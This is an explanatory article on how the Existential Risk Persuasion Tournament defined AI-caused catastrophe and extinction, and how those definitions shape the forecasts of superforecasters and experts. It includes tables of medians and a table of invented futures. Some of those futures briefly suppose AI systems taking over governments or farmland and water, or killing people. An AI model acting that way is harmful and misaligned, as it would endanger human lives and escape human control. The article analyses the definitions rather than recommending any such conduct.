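# How forecasting tournaments define AI catastrophe and extinction, and what the definitions do to the forecasts

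## What was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and why does the wording of its questions matter?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a study of how people judge threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022, putting the same questions to specialists in those threats and to generalists with proven records as forecasters. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the generalists. Neither group had changed its view much during the debate, even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

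Some of that gap could reflect different expectations about AI. Some could also come from how the question is worded, because two people who picture different events can give different numbers without disagreeing.

### How a forecasting tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, many people put probabilities on the same list of future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The research agency of the US intelligence services ran an influential one as a contest between teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* recounts that the winning team was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year they picked out the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them on teams together the next year. The questions were about events at most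 two years away, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. Superforecasters therefore have a measured record on short-range questions of that kind, but nobody has one on questions that run to 2100.

The contest used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible. Someone who says 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

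The scoring formula takes only a 1 or a 0 for each outcome. The resolution criteria are the written rules for choosing between them, and they specify what must happen, by when, and on whose evidence. They also give every forecaster the same event to consider, long before anyone knows the outcome.

Writing forecasting questions means turning vague ideas into things that people can observe and count, which researchers call operationalization. The XPT defined "widespread crop failure" as a fall of at least 70% in the world's production of primary crops within three years. Another question was when AI would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers with minimal human input. A post that FRI wrote with Bridget Williams gives the definition of "human" used in the question of when humanity will go extinct. A creature counts as human if it descends from the people of 2022 through an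 unbroken chain of live births, if it could have viable offspring with them, or if at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would classify it as *Homo*. The definition matters because the forecasters disagreed about whether technology would produce post-human beings. Without it, one forecaster could have counted a future full of such successors as survival and another as extinction, and their dates might have differed by centuries although they expected the same world.

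The superforecasters' answers about powerful AI illustrate how much the choice of definition can matter. According to FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they saw an even chance of "advanced AI", which the question defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2060. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply and fully substitute for human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.75% chance, also by 2070, to "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds the highest earlier year's by more than 15%. Not everyone answered the closing survey, so a little of the drop may come from who replied, but most of it must come from the definitions. A journalist could defend reporting either that superforecasters expect powerful AI by 2060 or that they give it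 less than one chance in twenty by 2070.

Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described a trade-off between rigour and relevance in question design in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Questions that resolve soon may have little to do with the survival of the species, while those that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. The paper recommended asking both kinds. The XPT accordingly had 45 shorter-run questions alongside the long-run ones about catastrophe and extinction.

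By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 shorter-run questions out of the tournament's 172, a total that presumably counts each date separately. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found superforecasters and domain experts almost equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. But accuracy on the scored questions had no detectable relation to forecasters' views on the risks by 2100, so the scores do little to show which group's extinction forecasts are more reliable.

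Waiting for the outcome won't help much either. If humanity still exists at the end of 2100, a forecast of 3% will earn a Brier score of 0.0018 and a forecast of 0.38% will earn about 0.00003, a difference far too small to show who judged better. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. For the distant dates, FRI therefore had to pay people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. On the most important questions, the resolution criteria contribute almost nothing to scoring and are useful because they give forecasters a shared understanding of what is being asked.

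### The tournament of 2022

The idea for the tournament dates from the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, with a table of personal estimates of the risks to humanity, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made one such risk vivid. Ezra Karger, an economist who became FRI's research director, and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of expert views on these risks and couldn't find one. Karger recalled in an interview, published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that "risk from AI" in the existing literature could mean anything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. "When you're starting with different definitions, disagreeing is really hard," he said. The team spent about six months on definitions and gave participants about three pages on what an AI-caused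 existential catastrophe meant.

Superforecasters came from the pool that Tetlock's earlier work had identified. FRI recruited the experts by advertising for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for three or four months. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general, so each group was small. About 30 were AI experts and about ten were nuclear experts. When FRI reports what "domain experts" thought about AI, it means those 30 or so people.

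FRI's pages all count 169 participants but give different sizes for the two groups. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the post with Williams lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The post's figures must be correct, because the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is based on 88 answers. FRI also put some of the questions to a separate sample of college graduates, most of them from Britain and the United States.

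The participants went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing what the others had said.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts now argued with each other, and asked for another revision.
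4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and updated if it had learned something.

Every participant answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection of the shorter-run questions. Participants had to explain their forecasts. Each team wrote a shared document giving the strongest argument for its median forecast, the reasoning behind plausible higher and lower ones, and the main points of dispute. The tournament produced more than five million words.

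A group's median forecast is the middle one when the individual probabilities are ranked from lowest to highest. FRI reports medians because a few extreme answers can shift an average a long way. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but one of them began the tournament at 21.9%. That answer alone would have added about a quarter of a percentage point to the average, some 2,500 times the median. However, a median doesn't show such outliers, and "the superforecasters thought" always refers to the middle forecast.

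The organisers put "persuasion" in the tournament's name because they wanted more than accurate numbers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued that a bare probability convinces few people, least of all policymakers, who want to know the reasoning behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other people's forecasts well. It hoped that debate between generalists and specialists would spread knowledge and bring their forecasts closer together. In July 2023, FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

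In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) treat the stalemate as a result of how people reason. They write that it would be odd if the participants had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they can't be proved wrong for decades. They also point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried the others were. This reading is reasonable, but people can also argue for months without agreeing because they have different events in mind. Saying that they hold "different beliefs" doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

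### Definitional and substantive gaps

Suppose Marta says there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Jonas says 20%. Marta would count a few drops on the windscreen, while Jonas is thinking of rain heavy enough to cancel a football match. They agree to count it as rain if the gauge at the airport collects at least one millimetre between midnight and midnight. Marta now says 50% and Jonas 30%, so the difference between their forecasts has shrunk from 60 points to 20. The 40 points that went away are the definitional gap, meaning the part of a difference that disappears when both sides answer the same precisely understood question. The other 20 points are the substantive gap, which remains because Marta expects the front to arrive in the afternoon and Jonas expects it to stall over the hills.

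How much of their disagreement is substantive depends on the rule they choose. Had they agreed to count any drop at all, Marta would have stayed at 80% and Jonas might have gone to 45%, leaving a substantive gap of 35 points rather than 20. A shared rule can also open a gap, since two people who both say 50% may have had different weather in mind.

Everyone in the XPT had the same three pages, but they may still have read the definitions differently. The college graduates' median year for human extinction was 2500, and their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. These answers don't fit together. In modelling cited by Williams and FRI, at least 10 billion more people are born before 2200 even if the world's birth rate falls to 1.2 children per woman, about half its present level. One reader of the post suggested that respondents had simply imagined an extinction and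 written down a year for it. If so, they answered an easier question than the one they were asked. Superforecasters and experts had more time and more practice, so they were less likely to make this kind of mistake, though they could still have made it.

When forecasting questions are worded differently, we can only guess how much of the gap between the forecasts comes from the wording. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong reputation, put the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100 at 25%. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, at 2.13%. A takeover might not kill that many people, and Samotsvety also excluded worlds in which some other disaster comes before sufficiently advanced AI. When a reader asked about the discrepancy in a comment on the *Summary of posts*, the reply was that the two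 groups would probably still disagree a great deal if they forecast the same question, but that it would be hard to work out how much. Only a new survey with common wording could show how much of the 23-point gap comes from the definitions and how much from disagreement about the risk.

A third possibility is that the gap comes from how FRI chose and questioned people. If a newspaper had found Marta by advertising for readers worried about floods, her 50% would be sincere and would answer the agreed question, but it would be a poor guide to what the town thinks. The XPT's experts were volunteers, and FRI warned that they were not a representative sample of their fields. The way people are questioned can also affect their forecasts. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that most of what researchers know about eliciting good forecasts comes from questions whose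 true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how to do it for very small probabilities. Both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are far below that range.

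## What exactly counted as an AI catastrophe, and what counted as extinction?

The XPT's two main questions about AI were how likely it was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and how likely it was to drive humanity extinct or reduce the world population below 5,000. Participants answered both for 2030, 2050 and 2100. An AI system that killed 9% of humanity would meet neither threshold, one that killed 99% would meet only the first, and one that left 4,000 survivors would meet both.

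### The floor of 5,000 survivors

For the extinction question, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI. The population threshold already covers extinction, since zero is below 5,000. With about 8 billion people alive in 2022, the threshold is equivalent to one survivor in every 1.6 million people.

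Most disasters people imagine would leave far more survivors than that. In Scientific American, a scientist at the research organisation RAND points out that even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, 160 times the XPT's floor. The RAND researchers thought that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, but that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everybody.

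They also thought that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If so, the XPT's "extinction" includes some futures in which humanity recovers and leaves out some in which it is bound to die out. For example, 50,000 people scattered over several continents, with too few in any one place to raise a next generation, would stay above the floor until most of them had died, which may be after 2100. Still, a floor is easier to work with than literal extinction. If the floor were zero, one surviving submarine crew would be enough to rule out extinction, and nobody could confirm that the last person had died.

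The written arguments that Hadshar quotes show how teams interpreted the 5,000-person threshold. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand. Another doubted that even an AI obsessed with making paperclips would search every small island and jungle village for people. Both arguments address the question that FRI asked. But a third team wrote that, for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon, "it only takes a single uncontacted tribe that fully isolates itself". Such a tribe may have a few hundred members, so if it alone survived, the outcome would still count as extinction. If only uncontacted people survived, about half of them, by the first team's count, would have to live for the outcome not to count as extinction.

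Anyone who followed the third team's argument was estimating the chance that humans would die out completely, which is lower than the chance FRI asked for. The mistake can't have changed many forecasts by much, since few disasters would leave between one and 5,000 people alive. But the team made it despite having the definition and months to discuss it. In a closing survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants about "human extinction" again, this time without a population threshold.

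### A tenth of humanity in five years

The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is the death of 10% of humanity, or 800 million people in a world of 8 billion. The Second World War, the deadliest war in history, killed about 60 million, or roughly 2.5% of the people then alive. Karger and colleagues open their 2022 paper with a scenario that they count among the gloomiest for this century, in which great powers fight a war in the 2030s with biological, nuclear and automated weapons, and at least 600 million people die. That is 7.5% of 8 billion, so the XPT would not count this war as a catastrophe unless another 200 million people died.

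The question was about deaths that AI causes, so AI has to account for all 800 million deaths that make up the 10%. About 62 million people die in an ordinary year, or some 310 million over five years, a little under 4% of humanity. If those deaths counted, AI would have to kill only another 490 million people, about 6% of humanity, to reach the threshold.

A smaller ambiguity is whether to count a plague's victims or its excess deaths, the measure that statisticians often used for COVID-19. The counts differ because some of the people a plague kills in its first year would have died of something else by the fifth. If the victims were a cross-section of humanity, that would be true of about 4% of them. A plague that killed 10.2% of humanity would then cause excess deaths of only 9.8% over the five years, which is below the 10% threshold. The difference would be larger if the plague mostly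 killed the old, but hardly anyone's forecast can depend on which count is used.

The five-year window matters far more for slow disasters. Suppose AI systems gradually take over land, water and energy, and the population shrinks by 8% every five years from 2025 to 2100. After those 15 periods, 0.92^15, or about 29%, of the population is left, which is 2.3 billion of the original 8 billion people. The loss of 5.7 billion is about seven times the number of deaths the question required, but the answer is still no because no five-year period saw a loss of more than 10%.

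This result assumes that the losses come evenly and that births only just replace ordinary deaths. If 8% of people died in December 2034 and another 8% in January 2035, both losses would fall within one five-year window, and the combined 15% loss would count as a catastrophe. Births over five years currently equal about 8% of the population, twice the number of ordinary deaths. If that continued, AI could kill 8% of people in every period and the population would shrink by only about 4% each time, so 54% would remain in 2100.

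If the population shrank by exactly 10% every five years, the largest decline that does not count as a catastrophe, it would take almost 700 years to fall from 8 billion to the extinction threshold of 5,000. AI therefore cannot cause extinction by 2100 without also causing a catastrophe, so a forecaster who understands both questions cannot consider extinction the more likely of the two.

The dates are deadlines, so a forecast for 2100 also covers anything that happens by 2030 or 2050. "By 2100" is slightly vague, since it could mean the start or the end of the year. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later FRI study that reused the extinction question, described the outcome as a fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100. A question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), also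 uses "before". The two readings differ by a year at most, and few people have different views about AI in 2099 and AI in 2100.

### What "caused by AI" required

McCaslin and colleagues also explain when the XPT counted AI as the cause of an extinction. AI had to be "the direct or proximate cause of the deaths", which covered events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" AI's substantial involvement within the year before. They give this rule only for extinction, but the catastrophe question presumably used it too, since FRI asked the two as a pair.

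The phrases "but for" and "proximate cause" come from the law. A court asks whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did, and it uses proximate cause to exclude contributions too remote to blame. The XPT's definition depends on what AI contributed, regardless of what anyone intended. Human misuse of AI therefore counts if the disaster would not have happened without the AI. If terrorists could never have made a pathogen without an AI system's help, the deaths count as caused by AI, even though the terrorists intended them and the system did what they asked.

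Metaculus treated misuse differently from the XPT. It asked about catastrophes "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode", and a weapon that works as its owner intended probably doesn't count as a failure. A forecaster who expects most of the harm to come from people misusing AI should therefore give a higher probability on the XPT question than on the Metaculus one.

The XPT teams that Hadshar quotes on the catastrophe question did consider how people might use AI. One worried that overconfident armed forces would use AI in their strategic planning and accidentally end up in a nuclear war. Another listed the use of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) in war, nuclear materials, pathogens, energy, food and finance. A third discussed whether AI would make a nuclear first strike easier or harder.

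The third team's argument is hard to fit to the rule. Suppose AI raises the chance of a nuclear war from 1% a year to 1.5%. AI would then cause one in every three wars, but nobody could say which one. A forecaster who counts every war in which AI played some part will report three times as much risk as one who counts only the extra wars, even though they expect the same wars. The phrase "extremely unlikely" doesn't settle this either, because a war that kills a tenth of humanity is extremely unlikely in any given year, with or without AI. To apply the test, a judge would have to work out what would have happened in a particular crisis without AI.

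The rule's one-year limit excludes slow influences. If AI spends a decade weakening governments and a war follows three years later, AI's part in it is probably too old to count. McCaslin and colleagues require AI to be "the" direct or proximate cause in one place and "a" proximate cause in another. A war that starts because a faulty AI system gives a panicking general bad information has at least two proximate causes, so it easily meets the second version but might not meet the first. As AI spreads through offices and governments, more disasters of every kind will have some AI involvement in the year before them, so the probability of a catastrophe that counts as AI-caused can rise even if AI gets no more dangerous.

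FRI had imagined a panel of 100 biology professors to define "human". Deciding who or what caused a war would need something like a panel of historians with access to military logs, because a census can't show the cause. In practice, each forecaster decided what counted as caused by AI. Under reciprocal scoring, nobody's pay for the dates after 2030 depended on a ruling about what AI had caused.

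Different readings of the causation rule can't explain the whole gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. The superforecasters' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and the experts' was 12%. FRI also asked for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and the superforecasters' median was 9.05%. Suppose the superforecasters had read the rule as narrowly as possible and the experts as broadly as possible. If the superforecasters had instead blamed AI for every catastrophe they expected, including natural pandemics, their median would have risen by about 7 points, which is less than the gap of about 10.

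The limit is tighter for extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1%, so the same change could have added at most about 0.6 percentage points to their 0.38% for AI, which was 2.6 points below the experts' 3%. The real effect must have been much smaller than these limits, since it is hard to believe that superforecasters expected AI to bring about almost every disaster and then left nearly all of those disasters out of their AI forecasts.

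### Why FRI counted deaths

The most likely reason for defining catastrophe by a death toll is the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Karger and colleagues place the things people might want to measure on a line that runs from quantities with precise units, such as time, to categories that can't be put in order, such as literary genres. A death toll belongs near the precise end, and Toby Ord's "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, belongs near the other. Ord's concept may be closer to what people fear about AI, but nobody could measure in 2100 how much potential humanity had left. Deaths can be counted, and hundreds of millions of them would matter on anyone's view.

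FRI later moved somewhat closer to Ord's view. In 2023 it adopted a main outcome that included extinction and collapses lasting a million years, as its researcher Josh Rosenberg explained, commenting as Jhrosenberg.

McCaslin and colleagues describe how FRI's question writers worked in their study, and their tests also suit the XPT's thresholds. The writers drafted several versions of each question. They checked each for false alarms, where the answer would be yes although the thing they cared about had not happened, and for misses, where the answer would be no although it had. They also considered how easily someone could settle the answer and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. By these tests, the threshold of 10% of humanity is almost free of false alarms, because 800 million deaths would clearly be a catastrophe. It does badly on misses, because it excludes both the war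 with 600 million deaths and the slow loss of 5.7 billion people.

Defining a catastrophe by something other than deaths can make a forecasting question much more complicated. One question was whether AI systems would strip people of basic rights by 2030. The answer would be yes if, in any country, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Three further conditions covered travel, internet access, and housing or employment. The question has five conditions and ten numbers in total, and a forecaster has to estimate the likelihood of each condition before combining the results. A question based on deaths can use a single condition, such as "more than 10% of humans die within five years."

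The choice of 10% rather than 5% or 20% is harder to trace. Metaculus had used the same pair of numbers, a tenth of humanity within five years, in a set of questions about global catastrophes that opened in October 2018. FRI may have taken them from there, or both may have followed an older convention. A survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar cites, had asked about a superintelligent AI killing a billion people, or 12.5% of 8 billion. The 10% figure is not a natural boundary, and the study that Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports set its threshold at a million deaths, 800 times lower.

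For extinction, Metaculus had asked about a population fall of more than 95%, which could leave up to 400 million people alive. The XPT's threshold is 5,000 people, 80,000 times lower. Two forecasts of "extinction risk from AI" can therefore differ greatly just because they define extinction differently.

### Eight invented cases

The table applies both rules, with 2100 as the deadline, to eight imaginary futures.

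| What happens | More than 10% dead in five years? | Fewer than 5,000 alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release a pathogen that an AI system designed for them, and 12% of humanity dies in three years | Yes | No |
| An AI early-warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, and the nuclear war and famine that follow kill 15% in four years | Yes | No |
| Armies with autonomous weapons fight a world war that kills 600 million people | No | No |
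| AI systems take control of every government, and everybody lives | No | No |
| A plague that an AI system made and released leaves only an isolated tribe of 900 | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system starts killing people in 2099, a fifth of humanity is dead by the end of 2100, and the population reaches 4,000 in 2101 | Yes | No |
| People come to prefer AI companions to partners, and nobody has a child after 2030 | No | No |
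| AI systems take over farmland and water, and the population shrinks by 8% every five years | No | No |

The sixth case misses the deadline for extinction by a few months. This hardly affects the forecasts, because someone who expects such a disaster will rarely be sure of the year and will spread the probability over many years. The fourth case, by contrast, would not count as extinction under any later deadline.

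In the case without births, the youngest person alive in 2100 would be about 70, and hundreds of millions of people would remain, far above the extinction threshold. The 10% threshold is harder to apply. With no young people left, more than a tenth of humanity would die of old age in a five-year period well before 2100, which would satisfy the short wording of the question. But preventing births would not make AI the cause of those deaths, and a rule about deaths doesn't count people who were never born. Humanity would be on course to end within a few decades without meeting either definition.

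The verdict on the first case depends on facts the table leaves out. If the terrorists had a competent biologist who could have made the pathogen without help, the AI system only saved them time, and the case fails the "but for" test. If they stored the finished pathogen for two years before releasing it, AI's involvement fell outside the one-year limit, and the deaths might not count either.

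## How far apart were the two groups at each threshold and date?

The AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for both outcomes at all three dates. The table lists the final medians that Hadshar reports for 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts (29 on extinction). The last two columns show two measures of the gap between the groups.

| Outcome and date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
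|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |

Hadshar's post puts the ratios between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 at about four for catastrophe and about ten for extinction. The ratios calculated from the medians in the same post are 5.6 and 7.9, which are much closer to each other.

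### Ratios and percentage points

The ratio is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters', and the gap is the difference between the two medians in percentage points. As the deadline moves from 2030 to 2100, the ratio for catastrophe falls from 35 to 5.6, while the gap grows from a third of a point to almost ten points. The ratio falls because the superforecasters' 2030 figure is so low that their 2100 figure is 213 times as high, compared with 34 times for the experts. The gap grows because the experts' figure rises by almost 12 points and the superforecasters' by only two.

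Which threshold divides the groups more also depends on the measure. In the forecasts for 2100, the ratio between the groups is larger for extinction, but the gap in percentage points is larger for catastrophe.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that whether to measure the gap in percentage points or as a ratio depends on what someone wants to do with the forecasts. Cost-benefit calculations multiply the probability of a disaster by its cost, so the ratio between two forecasts is also the ratio between the results. If avoiding extinction were worth $100 trillion, removing the superforecasters' 0.38% risk would be worth $380 billion and removing the experts' 3% risk would be worth $3 trillion. Forecasts of 50% and 60% are much further apart in points, but the results would differ by only a fifth. Rodriguez mentioned Matt Clancy's study of whether the returns to science are good, whose results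 changed a great deal depending on which group's forecasts Clancy used.

The gap in percentage points matters more than the ratio to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level. If the target for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, the superforecasters' estimate is already within it, and the experts' estimate is more than twice as high as the target. If the target for extinction is also 5%, both groups' estimates are within it, although the ratio between them is larger for extinction than for catastrophe.

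The ratio also shows roughly how much evidence it would take to move a forecaster from one group's estimate to the other's. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a superforecaster at 0.38% would move to about 3% after seeing evidence eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A positive result from a medical test that catches 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people is evidence of that strength. For extinction by 2030, the evidence would have to be 200 times as likely.

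The two groups had similar priorities even though their probabilities were far apart. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. It also asked how they would split $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the closing survey the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the margin, even though they thought it deserved less total funding than nuclear risk.

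### From catastrophe to extinction

Since AI can't cause extinction by these dates without also causing a catastrophe, the probability of extinction is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that a catastrophe, if it happens, goes all the way to extinction:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives an implied probability of extinction given a catastrophe. The ratio between the groups' extinction medians equals the ratio between their catastrophe medians multiplied by the ratio between these implied probabilities.

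| Date | Implied chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction: superforecasters | The same: AI experts | Extinction ratio, split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 5.7% | 200 = 35 × 5.7 |
| 2050 | 4.1% | 22% | 37 = 6.8 × 5.4 |
| 2100 | 18% | 25% | 7.9 = 5.6 × 1.4 |

In the forecasts for 2100, most of the disagreement appears at the 10% threshold. The experts thought a catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and the ratio for extinction was only 1.4 times larger. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, the 10% threshold accounts for about 84% of the gap in the extinction forecasts. In the forecasts for 2050, it accounts for only a little over half, because the superforecasters thought a catastrophe by then would almost never cause extinction, while the experts thought it would more than one time in five.

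Subtracting the 2050 forecasts from the 2100 forecasts gives the implied risk for the second half of the century. For the superforecasters, this is 1.4% for catastrophe and 0.35% for extinction. For the experts, it is 7% and 1.9%. Extinction makes up about a quarter of this later catastrophe risk in both groups (25% and 27%). Only 8% of the superforecasters' extinction risk for the whole period falls before 2050, compared with 37% of the experts'.

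We would expect this if both groups thought only very advanced AI could hunt down the last survivors, and the superforecasters expected such AI later. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The subtraction is only a rough guide, though, since an extinction in 2055 could be the end of a catastrophe that began in 2045.

The split also limits how much of the gap could come from misreading the extinction threshold. Some participants, like the team that thought the survival of a single uncontacted tribe would be enough to avoid extinction, may have forgotten the floor of 5,000 people. That mistake would affect only the extinction forecasts. Even if it explained the whole factor of 1.4 by 2100, the groups would still differ by a factor of 5.6 on catastrophe. By 2050, misreading could in principle explain more, though hardly a factor of 5.4.

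All of these figures come from dividing one median by another, so they may not match any forecaster's opinion. Suppose Anna gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and extinction 0.9%, Ben gives them 2% and 0.01%, and Clara gives them 10% and 0.1%. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, which implies a 5% chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction. Anna's figure for that chance is 90%, Ben's is 0.5% and Clara's is 1%. To find out what a typical participant thought, we would have to divide each person's extinction forecast by their catastrophe forecast and take the median of the results. That median could be higher or lower than the implied figure, so groups whose implied figures differ by a factor of 1.4 may well have agreed about the chance or disagreed about it twofold.

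The forecasts for 2030 are so small that they support few conclusions. The superforecasters' median for extinction was one in a million. If it had been one in 100,000, the ratio between the two groups' extinction forecasts would have dropped from 200 to 20. The factor for the step from catastrophe to extinction would have dropped from 5.7 to about 0.6, and the experts would have seemed more optimistic than the superforecasters about surviving a catastrophe. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people may be unable to distinguish between one in a billion and one in a million, and that this is hard to check because events so unlikely almost never happen whichever figure is right.

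The superforecasters' small extinction forecasts don't add up well. FRI asked separately about extinction from any cause, and their median by 2050 was 0.3%. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural events by the same date add up to about 0.04%. FRI didn't ask about pathogens for 2050, but the superforecasters gave them only a 0.012% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and people may have left room for dangers nobody had listed, but a total more than five times the sum of its parts suggests that many of these figures are imprecise. The forecasts for catastrophe by 2100 are much more consistent. Those for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events add up to 8%, and the forecast for any cause was 9.05%.

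### AI compared with other risks

The next table compares the groups on the other risks by 2100, because we would learn little about AI from the gap on AI if the experts had been more worried than the superforecasters about every risk to the same degree. Each row uses the experts in that field, except the last, which uses all the experts in the tournament. The superforecasters' figure comes first in each pair.

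| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe | Ratio | Points | Extinction | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% and 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 | 0.38% and 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% and 8% | 2 | 4 | 0.074% and 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% and 3% | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.01% and 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% and 0.85% | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.0018% and 0.01% | 5.6 | 0.01 |
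| Any cause | 9.05% and 20% | 2.2 | 11 | 1% and 6% | 6 | 5 |

Among the individual risks, the gap in percentage points is widest for AI at both thresholds, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it announced the results. AI also has the largest ratio between the two groups' forecasts for catastrophe. For extinction, the ratio for nuclear weapons is almost as large as AI's, and the ratio for engineered pathogens is more than ten times AI's.

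The figure of 100 for engineered pathogens is less reliable than the others. FRI's funders worried that open discussion of the worst pandemics could spread dangerous information. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, FRI therefore asked these questions only in one-off surveys before and after the tournament and didn't ask for written arguments. Seven biorisk experts answered the closing survey, half as many as answered the opening one. Between the surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction fell about tenfold, and the experts' rose slightly. With so few experts, one or two different answers could have moved their median a long way.

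The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives medians for the superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts. The experts' median for nuclear extinction is 7.4 times the superforecasters'. Their median for nuclear catastrophe is twice as high, and the remaining factor of 3.7 comes from the implied share of catastrophes that would end in extinction, which is 6.9% for the experts and 1.9% for the superforecasters. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the nuclear gap is already present at the 10% threshold, compared with 84% of the AI gap.

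FRI suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. Forecasters who agree about how likely a war is can still differ widely on whether anyone would survive it. In the teams' written arguments, which fit FRI's suggestion, some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter. Others doubted that a global nuclear war would, and several pointed out that most of the bombs would fall on the Northern Hemisphere.

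FRI also asked about a much lower nuclear threshold, the chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. The medians were 4% for the superforecasters and 4.5% for the experts. For the same date, the groups differed by a factor of 2 on the deaths of a tenth of humanity and by a factor of 20 on extinction. Only four nuclear experts answered the question about 1,000 deaths, so the near-agreement may be luck, but the ratio between the groups' medians grows steadily as the outcome gets worse. The ratio also grows between the two AI thresholds, most of all for the earlier dates. The XPT's main AI questions started at a tenth of humanity, so they don't show whether the groups would have been as close on a smaller AI disaster.

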